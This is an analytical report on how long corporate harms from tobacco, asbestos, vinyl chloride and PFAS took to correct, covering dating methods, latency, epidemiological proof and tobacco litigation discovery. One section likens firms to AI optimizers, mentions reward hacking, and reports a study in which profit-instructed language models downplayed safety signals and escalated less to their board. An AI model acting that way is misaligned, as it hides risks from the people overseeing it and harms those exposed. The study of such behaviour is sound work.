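# How long corporate mass harms took to correct, and what forced the correction

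## What counts as a correction lag

A correction lag is the time between when someone inside a company first knows that its product or operation is harming people and when the harm largely stops. This has often taken years. The standard product cases are cigarettes, asbestos, leaded petrol and PFAS (long-lived industrial chemicals now found in drinking water). Enron and Wirecard, which falsified their accounts while investors kept buying the shares, are the standard frauds. Usually something outside the company has to stop the harm, and finding out what is much of the reason to study the lag.

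The best-known collection of such dates is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), in which specialists on fourteen hazards worked out when the early warnings came and what anyone did with them. The agency dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and the signal for action on CFCs (the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer) to 1974, though it acknowledges that some people would put the CFC date earlier. It measures from the first warning by anyone. A study of corporate conduct must separately measure from when the firm knew, because the two dates can be decades apart, and either can come first.

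### Three dates and the lags between them

*First internal knowledge* is the earliest date on which a document shows that someone with standing in the firm believed a specific harm was real or likely. *Public evidence* is the earliest date on which credible evidence of the same harm was available to outsiders. *Effective remedy* is the first date on which the harmful exposure or practice had largely ended because of something the firm could not reverse alone. Compensation has a separate date.

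```
first internal            public                 effective
knowledge                 evidence               remedy
    |---- concealment lag ----|---- response lag ----|
    |---------------- correction lag ----------------|
```

Suppose a company toxicologist writes to the head of research in 1960 that a solvent is damaging workers' livers. A university group publishes the same finding in 1972, and a ban takes effect in 1985. The concealment lag is 12 years, the response lag is 13 years, and the correction lag is their sum, 25 years.

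The concealment lag and the response lag are measured separately because they call for different remedies. A long concealment lag suggests that the evidence was kept in closed files, while a long response lag means that the evidence was public but nobody with enough power acted on it. The word "concealment" is too harsh, though, because the lag measures only years, and a firm may fail to disclose a finding through disorganization as well as secrecy.

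The concealment lag can also be negative. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898. If the earliest evidence in an asbestos company's files that it believed the dust was harmful dated from 1933, its concealment lag would be minus 35 years, and all the delay that mattered would be in the response.

### One clock for each claim

The question of when "the tobacco industry knew" has no single answer, because the industry knew several things and learned them in different ways.

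Most of the evidence that smoking causes disease was available to company scientists in published research. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified in the US government's racketeering suit against the cigarette makers that he had never talked with a scientist at the company who denied the link. He based his own view on the epidemiology in the Surgeon General's reports, which anyone could buy, and on the company's knowledge of the chemicals in smoke. The D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted his testimony at length. The concealment lag for this claim is therefore short or even negative. The companies' offence was publicly denying a link that their own staff accepted.

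The tobacco industry's claim about nicotine had a different correction lag from its claim about disease, so an average of the two would describe neither. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018), a study of internal Philip Morris documents, reports that the industry had believed since the 1960s that nicotine was addictive. The Surgeon General's 1964 report called smoking a habit, and nicotine was not officially designated as addictive until 1988. In 2000, Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine was addictive.

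Even the claim that "nicotine is addictive" has to be worded precisely before it can be dated. The 1964 committee used 1957 World Health Organization definitions that classed nicotine as "habituation" rather than addiction, and the pharmacologist who persuaded the committee to use them had undisclosed ties to the industry. Elias and colleagues found that scientists inside Philip Morris in the 1990s doubted the narrower claim that people smoke exclusively for the nicotine. According to a 1996 internal paper, calling nicotine addicting might be good public health but "does not appear to be good science". A lawyer could quote that line to show that the company did not believe in addiction, but it is better evidence that the wording of the claim matters.

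### Where the dates are open to dispute

A firm knows something only through the people in it, and American courts have argued for more than a century about which people count. In 1909 the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to charge a corporation with the knowledge of agents acting within their authority. That did not settle what a corporation knows when no one person has all the facts. Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes the case that addressed this, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer moved large sums through several tellers at once, keeping each transaction just under the $10,000 at which a bank must file a report. The judge told the jury that if several employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all those parts, and the bank lost its appeal.

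Most scholars read this "collective knowledge" doctrine as having no limit. Elliott points out that a tax preparer could then be guilty because one clerk filed a false return in good faith while the colleague who knew better was out sick. Other scholars would apply the doctrine only to firms that deliberately avoided finding out. The law firm Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that the doctrine appears only sporadically in the case law. In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial because a collective-knowledge instruction conflicted with the False Claims Act's standard of knowledge. In the tobacco case, the same court had looked instead at the state of mind of the officers and employees who "made, ordered, or approved" each statement. The cigarette makers still objected. Altria Group's *Petition for a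 Writ of Certiorari* (2010) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and decide whether a corporation can intend to defraud without evidence that any particular individual in it did.

A middle course seems best for dating a company's knowledge. At least one identifiable person must have believed in the harm, and that person's job must have been to judge the hazard or act on it, as a research director, medical officer, company lawyer or executive would. Separate facts held in different offices do not add up to knowledge. Unlike the fraud test, this test does not require that the same person later spoke to the public. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, said on television that cigarettes posed no hazard to pregnant women or their infants. Helmut Wakeham, his vice president for research, had given him contrary information two years earlier. A fraud case would need to show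 that Cullman received that information, but the concealment lag would start from the earliest document showing that Wakeham himself believed in the harm. Because earlier papers may be lost or privileged, this date is the latest at which knowledge can have begun, and the true lag may be longer.

The length of a correction lag depends on how strong the evidence must be before the count starts. The European Environment Agency describes a range of "levels of proof", from "reasonable grounds for concern" up to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law, and calls the choice among them a political decision. For asbestos, that choice can move the starting date by 67 years. Deane's warning in 1898 was followed by observations in workers in 1910 and dust experiments on rats in 1911. A British official later judged these to have been reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the agency recounts that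 factory inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. The agency itself treats asbestos as a risk with known effects and known probabilities only from 1965. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, so the response lag is 100 years counted from Deane's warning, 87 from the rat experiments and 33 from 1965.

This report sets a low threshold for public evidence: a specific, recorded observation by a competent person, available to outsiders, that gives reasonable grounds for concern. The main reason is consistency. First internal knowledge requires only a belief that the harm is "real or likely", so a stricter test for public evidence would lengthen the concealment lag merely because the tests differed. The nicotine dates contain some of this error. They compare the companies' private belief in the 1960s with the Surgeon General's official designation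 in 1988, although outsiders had begun to see nicotine as an addictive drug before then. The gap is real, but 1988 is the latest possible end date.

The end date is the hardest to determine, because firms often pay without changing what they do. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, observed that some corporations treat legal penalties as part of the cost of doing business. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other tobacco companies settled with 46 American states for US$206 billion over 25 years, but that sum is little help in dating the end of any particular practice. A firm's own promises are just as unreliable. Internal documents show that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective and promoted them to avoid binding rules, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest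 is essential to progress*, a review of the lessons of tobacco control.

A remedy counts only if the firm cannot undo it alone. In 1999, weeks after the government filed its racketeering suit, Philip Morris changed its website to acknowledge the evidence that smoking is addictive, then argued in court that this ruled out future fraud. The change does not count as a remedy because the company could easily have reversed it. The remedy for denial dates from 2006, when a federal court permanently barred the companies from denying that nicotine is addictive. The correction lag for addiction itself is still running because cigarettes are still on sale.

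### Lags in nature and lags in society

Some of the delay in these cases is outside anyone's control. An injury can appear decades after the exposure that caused it (this interval is called latency), and a polluted lake can take decades to recover after the pollution ends. Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025), in *Time lags in environmental governance*, a review of 101 publications, offer a way to separate this kind of delay from human slowness. They start from a standard model of environmental problems with five stages: a Driver (economic or social demand) creates a Pressure (such as emissions), which changes the State of the environment, which has an Impact, which prompts a Response. They then add time lags between the stages.

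| Where the lag arises | Lag | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem | Initial | Onset of human pressure | Observed impact |
| Ecosystem | Feedback | Reduction of the pressure | Improvement in state and impact |
| Society | Driver | Driver | Pressure |
| Society | Response | Impact | Policy response |
| Society | Implementation | Policy response | Its effect on the other stages |

Latency corresponds to the initial lag. The feedback lag comes after effective remedy, so a correction lag excludes it. The feedback lag can be very long. Re-emission from old deposits accounts for about 60% of the mercury now settling out of the atmosphere, and models predict that those deposits would continue to matter for centuries if all human emissions stopped. Hocherman and colleagues start their "response lag" when the impact appears, but the timeline above starts it when outsiders have credible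 evidence of the impact. Those are different years when latency is long or the evidence is held in a company's files.

The typology is a model of ecosystems and has no stage for what a polluter privately knows. The review comes closest with PFAS, where manufacturers had evidence of harm by around 1970 and drinking-water guidelines followed some 60 years after the first such evidence. Hocherman and colleagues borrow the phrase "unseen science" for findings of this kind and treat the time it takes to release them as a further phase of delay. That phase is the concealment lag. They also repeat the point that American chemical law let companies sell substances without safety testing, which gave them a reason not to test. A firm that never looks for harm has no date of first internal knowledge, so under the scheme above it can look better than a firm that looked and kept quiet. No dating rule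 fixes this, so a short concealment lag has to be read with that limitation in mind.

### The channels

A channel is a route by which outside pressure reaches a firm, and a trigger is the event that activates a channel. Eight channels recur in the documented cases.

- Litigation discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, brings internal files into the open.
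- Liability makes the firm pay for injuries, above all in mass torts, where many people sue over the same product.
- Independent scientists measure exposures and injuries without needing the firm's permission to publish.
- Regulators can demand data, set limits and ban a product outright.
- Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, profit if the price falls, and so have a reason to go looking for fraud.
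- Journalists publish what insiders, documents and victims tell them.
- Employees see the operation from inside and can object, refuse or carry the evidence out.
- Disasters act as focusing events: sudden, visible harms that put a hazard on the public agenda whether or not anyone had warned of it.

### Why writers on AI compare firms with optimizers

An automated optimizer is a software system that adjusts its own outputs to raise a measured score, such as clicks, profit or a training reward. A profit-seeking company fits much the same description, as people who worry about such software have long said. Kuipers argued that corporations already meet the textbook definition of an intelligent agent. The novelist Charlie Stross called them "slow AIs" in a 2017 lecture reported in Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017). O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, added that the executives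 and directors who are meant to restrain the company hold stock options, and so share its objective. He also noted that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, was held to account only when the damage was largely done.

The closest technical parallel is reward hacking, in which a system scores well by following the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this with a corporation that looks for loopholes in the law or breaks the law when nobody can detect it. The corporate comparison appeals to lawyers because, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes, human law has had to deal for centuries with systemic harm from corporations and governments, whose capabilities exceed any individual's.

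Companies can also give their objective directly to software. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports 3,600 trials on eight language models. When instructed to maximize profit, the models rated the same ambiguous safety signals as less severe, a shift of 6.8 percentage points, even though the instruction also warned against failing to surface material risks. Escalation to the governing board fell by 13.9 points. An equally forceful instruction to pursue safety produced no comparable shift. The trials used set scenarios and do not establish how such a model would behave inside a working company, but they reproduce the step at which a concealment lag begins.

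The main objection is that firms consist of people and answer to the law. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* grants that tobacco companies have at times acted psychopathically, but lists several restraints on companies. Their managers personally face legal sanctions, their staff have interests besides the company's, and companies have no basic speed advantage over the humans inside them. Kuipers adds that the law does not require a company to maximize profit above everything else. In *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*, Miles emphasizes that companies get a great deal of work done but react slowly enough that even governments can sometimes catch them.

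This seems right as an argument against treating companies as a model of superhuman software, but it has a different implication for how long correction takes. Most of the channels listed above work because firms consist of people. Employees write memos that a court can later demand, some of them talk to reporters, and executives can be afraid of prison. The corporate record therefore shows how long correction took with all of that help.

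## Why slow and scattered harms are hard to prove

Some of the delay in correcting corporate harms would remain even if every firm published everything it knew. An injury can take decades to appear, and then it usually looks like an ordinary illness. The people who have it may live far apart and have no reason to suspect a common cause. Nobody can tell how much of a delay came from concealment without some measure of these obstacles.

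### Latency

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, typically appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes asbestos. Lung cancer rates tend to follow smoking rates by 20 to 30 years. American cigarette consumption per adult peaked in the early 1960s, but the lung cancer death rate among American men did not peak until around 1990.

When a disease takes decades to appear, the product that causes it can reach peak sales before anyone has counted a victim. Suppose the delay is thirty years, and sales double every ten years over that period and then level off. When the first year's customers fall ill, sales are eight times their starting level. Those customers account for only about 1% of the exposure so far. The other 99% will keep producing cases for another thirty years, even if the firm withdraws the product that day.

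Vinyl chloride, the gas from which manufacturers make PVC plastic, grew much faster than that. Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, in *Vinyl chloride*, a history of the chemical written for the European Environment Agency, put world output at 450 tonnes in 1933, 145,000 tonnes in 1952 and about 7 million tonnes in 1971. The gas causes a rare liver cancer. In OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), the US workplace safety regulator put the average interval between first exposure and this cancer at about 20 years. The cases that doctors saw in the early 1970s thus came largely from exposures in the early 1950s, when output was about a fiftieth as large. (Tonnage is only a rough guide to how many people breathed the gas, and how much.)

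Latency also makes dangerous exposures look safe. Dow Chemical offered OSHA a group of 335 workers with no cases as evidence that levels below 200 parts per million (ppm) did no harm. OSHA gave this little weight because the group was small and left out many of the workers with more than 20 years of exposure. It also pointed out that if smaller doses take longer to cause tumours, workers exposed to them will look healthy for longer even if those doses are unsafe.

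### From a group to one patient

Epidemiologists measure this kind of harm by comparing groups. The relative risk, or RR, is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people without the exposure. If 3 in 10,000 exposed people develop a disease each year, against 2 in 10,000 others, the RR is 1.5. Of every three cases in the exposed group, two would have happened anyway and one is the product's doing. The share of exposed cases that the product accounts for is the attributable fraction:

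```
attributable fraction = (RR - 1) / RR
```

At an RR of 1.5 it is a third, and at an RR of 2 it is exactly a half.

A plaintiff must show that a product can cause her disease (general causation) and that it caused her own case (specific causation). Epidemiology has no method for establishing specific causation. According to *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the standard scientific manual for American judges, many courts instead relied on the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases among exposed people that is attributed to the exposure. They treated this share as the probability that the exposure caused the plaintiff's disease. A civil plaintiff has to show a probability above 50%, so the relative risk (RR) had to be above 2.

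The doubling rule makes compensation all or nothing. Suppose 300 people who used a product with an RR of 1.5 have the disease. The product caused about 100 of those cases, but each plaintiff has only a one-in-three chance of being among them, so they all lose and the firm pays nothing. At an RR of 2.1, the product caused 110 of 210 cases, but the firm may have to pay for all 210. Some judges and scholars have proposed damages in proportion to the probability of causation, but Green and colleagues wrote that, as of 2011, courts had not adopted such a rule for toxic substances.

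The doubling rule also ignores how common the disease is. A product with an RR of 1.5 for a disease that kills 1 person in 1,000 a year causes 500 extra deaths a year per million people exposed. A product with an RR of 50 for a disease that kills 1 person in a million a year causes only 49, yet it is the only one of the two that would leave its maker open to a lawsuit under the rule.

Some courts have let plaintiffs succeed with an RR below 2 if they have other evidence. Suppose genes account for half of the background cases of a disease and a test shows that the plaintiff does not carry them. Her background risk is then half the average, so an RR just above 1.5 in the population makes the product the more likely cause in her case. One federal judge wrote in 2002 that an RR of 2 was "not so much a password to a finding of causation" as one piece of evidence. Individual evidence can also defeat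 a claim. A defence lawyer's blog post, Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), cites a 2025 Illinois trial over colorectal cancer in which the plaintiff had not tested for a relevant mutation and the jury found for the drug maker. Texas law does require a doubling of risk, according to a 2009 federal appeals ruling cited in the same post.

A more technical objection is that the attributable fraction measures excess cases, not the probability of causation. If a chemical brings on at 60 a cancer that the patient would otherwise have had at 75, it has injured her without adding a case over her lifetime. For most chronic diseases of adulthood, epidemiologists cannot separate cases that an exposure brought forward from cases that it created, so the formula can understate how many people a product harmed. The average risk can also be much lower than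 the risk to a vulnerable minority. An RR of 1.5 might mean an RR of 5 for a tenth of the population and 1.1 for everyone else. The product would account for 80% of the cases in that tenth, but if nobody knows who belongs to it, those patients lose their lawsuits along with everyone else.

### How many cases a study needs

All of this assumes that somebody has already detected the risk. Counts of a rare disease vary by chance, roughly as the Poisson distribution predicts, so a group that would normally have *E* cases will often have a few more or a few fewer. An investigator usually wants a test that raises a false alarm over a harmless product no more than 5% of the time and catches a harmful one 80% of the time. (The 80% is the test's statistical power.) With a one-sided test, the number of background cases the group must be large enough to expect is approximately:

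```
E = [ (1.645 + 0.842 × √RR) / (RR - 1) ]²
```

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a disease that strikes 1 person in 10,000 a year, the formula gives:

| RR | Share of exposed cases due to the product | Expected background cases needed | Person-years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 8 | 80,000 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 29 | 290,000 |
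| 1.2 | 17% | 165 | 1,650,000 |

An exact calculation gives nine or ten instead of 8, but the pattern is the same. A person-year is one person followed for one year. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* puts the number of workers in American vinyl chloride and PVC plants in 1975 at 6,500. A study that followed all of them would need about 12 years to detect a doubling of such a disease and about 250 years to detect a 20% increase.

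These are the best cases, because they assume everyone in the study has been exposed long enough to fall ill. The first large study of American vinyl chloride workers, which the industry commissioned, found overall mortality at 75% of the rate for American men. That comparison can hide harm, because people with jobs are healthier than the general population, which includes people too ill to work. The study also missed about 75% of the longest-exposed workers and included many recent hires. When Joseph Wagoner, an independent investigator, located more of the long-exposed workers, he calculated 57% more cancer deaths than expected.

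This kind of dilution increases the size of the group a study needs. If the true RR is 2 but only a quarter of the group has passed the latency period, the RR for the whole group is 1.25 (assuming the same background rate throughout). By the formula, the study then needs 107 expected cases. An investigator who counted only the long-exposed quarter could start with a group less than a third as large.

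Readers often treat a study too small to detect a harm as evidence that no harm exists. Philippe Grandjean, in the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, blames this partly on a scientific tradition that demands repeated confirmation before it accepts a hazard. Pooling small studies helps, although studies that use different methods are hard to combine. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions*, describe two reviews of the same human evidence on magnetic fields from power lines and wiring. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the fields as a possible cause of one cancer, childhood leukaemia. California's health department, which aggregated the results statistically, listed three. "Possible" is a weak category, so this does not establish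 that the fields cause any of them, but it shows how much can depend on how reviewers combine inconclusive studies.

Often no one has studied the harm. In the 1980s the US National Research Council found that 78% of the most heavily produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity data. Grandjean's count of journal articles suggests that researchers keep studying metals and other hazards they already know well.

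### Victims who cannot find one another

If a product does $100 of damage to each of a million people, the total is $100 million, but no customer would spend $50,000 on experts and lawyers to recover $100. The firm would spend far more than that to keep selling. Economists call this a collective action problem, because all the victims would gain if somebody brought the case, but each does better by leaving it to somebody else. Class actions, and lawyers who work for a share of the winnings, exist partly to solve this problem. They work less well for illness, where each claimant has more at stake but may need separate proof of what made her ill. At a relative risk (RR) of 1.5, the product did not cause the illness of two-thirds of the patients who might join together, and nobody can tell which patients those are.

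The firms in an industry are few, know each other, and usually already have a trade association. In 1966 the volunteer body that then set American workplace limits was considering cutting the vinyl chloride limit from 500 ppm to 50. Fifty companies told the chairman of its committee that 50 ppm was too low, according to Soffritti and colleagues, and the body put off the change. By then the companies also knew that some workers in PVC plants had a painful disease that destroys the bones of the fingers. They had not told the workforce, and people who do not know they share an injury have no reason to organise over it.

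### The liver cancer at Louisville

Proof is far easier when a disease hardly exists outside the exposed group. A *signature disease* occurs only after a particular exposure, so a diagnosis is enough to identify the cause. Green and colleagues give two examples: asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Tortini disputes both, because doctors cannot always tell asbestosis from other kinds of scarring and the vaginal cancer existed before anyone gave DES to pregnant women. The objection is fair but matters little for detecting a harm, which only requires that the disease be very rare without the exposure.

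Liver angiosarcoma, a cancer of the liver's blood vessels, is very rare. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974) estimated that the United States had about 25 cases a year. It described four cases in one section of a B.F. Goodrich plant near Louisville, Kentucky, that employed about 270 people. In a country of somewhat over 200 million, 25 cases a year is about one for every 8 million people. At that rate, a workforce of 270 would have one case in roughly 30,000 years, but this one had four diagnoses in just over six years. Counting former employees would shorten that interval, but not nearly enough to explain the four cases. Arsenic and thorium dioxide (once used in X-ray imaging) also cause the cancer, but none of the four men had a history of exposure to either.

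Even so, the cluster was easy to miss. Doctors had diagnosed two of the men with cirrhosis and found the cancer only at autopsy, in one case more than seven years after the first diagnosis. John Creech, the plant's physician, and Maurice Johnson, a Goodrich medical director, made the connection because all the men had worked in the same department.

Regulators then acted quickly. NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace health, learned of the deaths on 22 January 1974. On 5 April OSHA cut the limit from 500 ppm to 50 as an emergency measure, and on 4 October it published a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over the working day. The plastics industry sued but lost its case in January 1975, and the rule took effect that April. The industry had predicted costs of up to $90 billion, but a later analysis put the actual cost at $278 million.

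Once the four cases of the rare liver cancer were public, there was little left to argue about, but whether vinyl chloride also causes brain cancer is still unsettled after a generation of argument. It may not. The World Health Organization's cancer agency linked the two in 1979, but many people who never went near a PVC plant also get brain cancer. A 1991 study of exposed workers, paid for by the chemical industry, reported an excess of brain cancer. Two years later, at the industry's request, two of the researchers publicly withdrew that conclusion. The Center for Public Integrity's *Making a cancer cluster disappear* describes an industry review from 2000 that still called the link unclear.

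### How much is left for concealment

Industry had the animal evidence before January 1974. Cesare Maltoni, an Italian cancer researcher whose work the industry partly funded, found tumours in animals that breathed 250 ppm, half the legal limit for workers. European and American companies signed an agreement in 1972 to keep his results confidential, and discussed them in Washington that November. In January 1973 NIOSH ordered companies to hand over what they knew about the chemical's hazards. EWG, an American campaign group, has published an industry memo from that month that records an agreement not to mention the European studies or cancer in announcements about the companies' own research. In July company representatives met NIOSH and mentioned only an earlier experiment, in which rats had developed tumours at 30,000 ppm.

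This secrecy accounts for few of the years of delay. The Louisville section opened in 1938, the first of the four men fell ill in 1964, and the cluster became public in 1974. Latency explains most of the 26 years before the first illness. Missed diagnoses and the small number of cases would have taken up much of the next ten even without a secrecy agreement, which covered only about the last 14 months. Secrecy may have caused even less delay than that, because Maltoni presented his early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, though regulators seem not to have noticed them.

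This count is too favourable to the companies, though. Latency delays only proof that depends on human cases. The rats exposed to 30,000 ppm had tumours within ten months, and Solvay, which commissioned the experiment, could have done so many years earlier. Latency also delays the harm caused by secrecy. A worker who first breathed the gas during those 14 months would, on average, have fallen ill in the early 1990s, so the deaths at Louisville are almost no guide to how much harm the secrecy did.

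Liver damage had a different history from liver cancer. Soviet scientists reported hepatitis-like inflammation in 15 of 48 exposed workers in 1949. A Dow toxicologist warned Goodrich in a 1959 letter that the 500 ppm limit would cause "appreciable injury", and Dow published its animal results in 1961. If that letter marks first internal knowledge, the concealment lag is minus ten years, the response lag is 26 and the correction lag is 16. Neither statistical difficulty nor secrecy about the basic finding explains such a delay. The companies' toxicologists thought the published evidence justified a limit of 50 ppm, but their employers resisted it.

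Once the latency period had passed, the harms of tobacco and asbestos were not statistically difficult to detect either. Green and colleagues put the relative risk of lung cancer at about 10 for smoking and 5 for asbestos. At a relative risk of 10, detecting the harm takes only a group in which half a background case would be expected, or 5,000 person-years for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people a year. The long delays that followed in both industries need another explanation. The European Environment Agency concluded from its first set of case studies that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

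That conclusion is based on hazards that someone eventually proved. A product that raised the rate of a common disease by 20% could kill more people than vinyl chloride did and never appear among the case studies, even if its maker hid nothing.

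## Litigation discovery and the tobacco companies' documents

In 1950 researchers in the United States and Britain separately reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Yet in March 1998 Geoffrey Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, testified at the trial of Minnesota's lawsuit against the cigarette makers that he did not know whether anyone had ever died of smoking. The state's lawyers had spent nearly four years obtaining the industry's internal papers through discovery.

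Discovery begins with written requests, such as a plaintiff's request for every document about smoking and lung cancer. The defendant must hand over what it has, object to the request, or claim that a document is privileged, which means the law lets the defendant keep it secret. The defendant must list the documents it withholds as privileged in a log that gives each one's author, date and subject. If the plaintiff disputes a refusal, a judge decides, sometimes after reading the document in private.

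Most material exchanged in discovery stays with the lawyers, usually under a protective order that forbids them to share it. Outsiders see a document only if someone files it in open court, uses it at trial, publishes it under a settlement or leaks it. Much of the evidence of who knew what in the asbestos, PFAS and social media cases also came from lawsuits.

### What the companies' files contained

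In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton 1999), an account of the Minnesota case by three of the state's lawyers, describes the survey, among other papers. Teague later said that the company's law department had advised against circulating the survey. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), toured the American industry. They reported that everyone they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer, except one person, who did not work for a tobacco company.

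If Teague's survey marks first internal knowledge, the concealment lag for lung cancer is minus three years, because the 1950 studies were already public.

The companies privately recognized that nicotine was addictive before the Surgeon General did. Charles Ellis, a senior BAT scientist, wrote in 1961 that "smokers are nicotine addicts". Two years later the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, BAT's American affiliate, wrote that it was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". The Surgeon General did not call nicotine addictive until 1988, so the concealment lag is at most 27 years. Philip Morris's admission in 2000 came 39 years after Ellis's note.

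### Why smokers kept losing

Smokers began suing in 1954, and for forty years the industry paid them nothing. *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, tried in 1960, was typical. The jury found for the companies without giving a reason, but the judge later said he was sure the jurors had not thought it proven that smoking caused Lartigue's cancer. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 1963, noting that a manufacturer is liable only for risks it could reasonably have foreseen.

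By the time of the trial, Teague's survey had been in Reynolds's files for seven years. Ciresi and colleagues think that documents like it "surely would have changed the verdict". That seems too confident. The survey relied on studies that Lartigue's own experts could have described, and a chemist's opinion of the literature cannot establish what made one man ill. It would have helped Lartigue more in showing that the company could have foreseen the harm. The industry's lawyers feared such papers. David Hardy, whose firm defended the companies for decades, warned Brown & Williamson in 1970 that proof of actual knowledge would largely prove a plaintiff's case and could also justify punitive damages.

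Almost none of these papers came out during the first three decades of lawsuits, as Walburn (1999) recalled in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*. By the 1980s cigarette packs carried warnings, and the companies now argued that everybody knew the risks and smokers had chosen to take them. The obvious reply was that smokers were addicted. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity arm, noted that the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. But the evidence that the companies privately agreed smoking was addictive was still in their files.

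The tobacco companies first had to hand over large numbers of confidential documents in the 1980s, when a New Jersey judge in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* made them produce thousands of pages. Walburn puts the total for that decade's lawsuits at about 1.7 million pages. The companies responded by making the suits ruinously expensive. They resisted even basic requests until a judge held a hearing, and questioned plaintiffs, experts and minor witnesses at great length. In 1988 a lawyer for Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, said they had won by making the other man spend all of his money.

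Confidentiality orders made this strategy much more effective. Normally, later plaintiffs can use what earlier ones found. The orders stopped lawyers from sharing documents, so each new plaintiff had to pay to fight for them again.

In 1992 Lee Sarokin, the federal judge in the companion case *Haines*, found enough evidence of fraud to override some of the companies' privilege claims. He also wrote that the industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation". An appeals court threw out his ruling on procedural grounds and gave the case to another judge because of such remarks. In 1993, after ten years of tobacco litigation, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw. The courts had not yet settled the privilege question.

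### Minnesota reads the files

In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of the company's documents. Mississippi and Minnesota sued the industry the same year to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Because the plaintiffs were states, the companies could not argue that they had chosen to smoke. Minnesota also sued under consumer protection laws that did not require proof that anyone had relied on the companies' statements. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, a health insurer, joined the state as a plaintiff, and the law firm representing them both could afford to put a team of senior lawyers on the documents for years.

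Many lawyers thought the leaked papers and those from New Jersey were all that anyone needed. The companies offered Minnesota the documents they had already produced in other cases, but the state refused and obtained far more. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and produced more than four million in Minnesota. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million, and BAT from none to several million. In total, the companies produced about 35 million pages.

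A reader may never find the important pages among 35 million, thousands of which were about tobacco beetles. When the parties expected only nine million pages, the trial judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, calculated that five lawyers working twelve hours a day and spending a minute on each page would need about nine years. By the same calculation, 35 million pages would take them about 37 years.

After *Cipollone*, the companies' lawyers indexed the documents on smoking and health, and Reynolds said that it had spent $90 million on its index. When Minnesota asked for these indices, the industry first claimed to have none that fitted the request, then argued that they were work product, the material a lawyer prepares for litigation. Work product that contains a lawyer's opinions is almost always protected from disclosure, but an opponent can get factual work product by showing substantial need. Fitzpatrick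 therefore ordered the companies to hand over only basic facts such as each document's number, date, author, recipient and title. The companies complied only after sixteen months, eight orders and the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear their appeal.

Walburn's team eventually copied one or two percent of the pages in the Minneapolis depository. Every other state with a tobacco suit then obtained the copies, so each plaintiff no longer had to start from nothing.

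Some papers had gone abroad. Philip Morris did much of its biological research at a laboratory in Cologne, and a handwritten note in the files of Thomas Osdene, its former research director, began with an instruction to ship all documents there. Important letters were to go to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy" them. When the state's lawyers asked about the note, Osdene invoked his right against self-incrimination. Judge Fitzpatrick ordered Philip Morris to search its foreign affiliates. American Tobacco, which had merged into Brown & Williamson, never fully obeyed a similar order. He imposed penalties totalling $500,000 and told the jurors that they could assume the missing research was unfavourable. In a case worth billions, accepting these sanctions might have been better for the company than handing over the research.

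### Privilege and the crime-fraud exception

The most useful documents were the ones the companies withheld. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice or a lawyer gives it, so that people can ask how to obey the law without creating evidence against themselves. The companies claimed attorney-client privilege or work-product protection for more than 230,000 documents. About 40% of Reynolds's claims, covering more than 19,000 documents, concerned scientific research.

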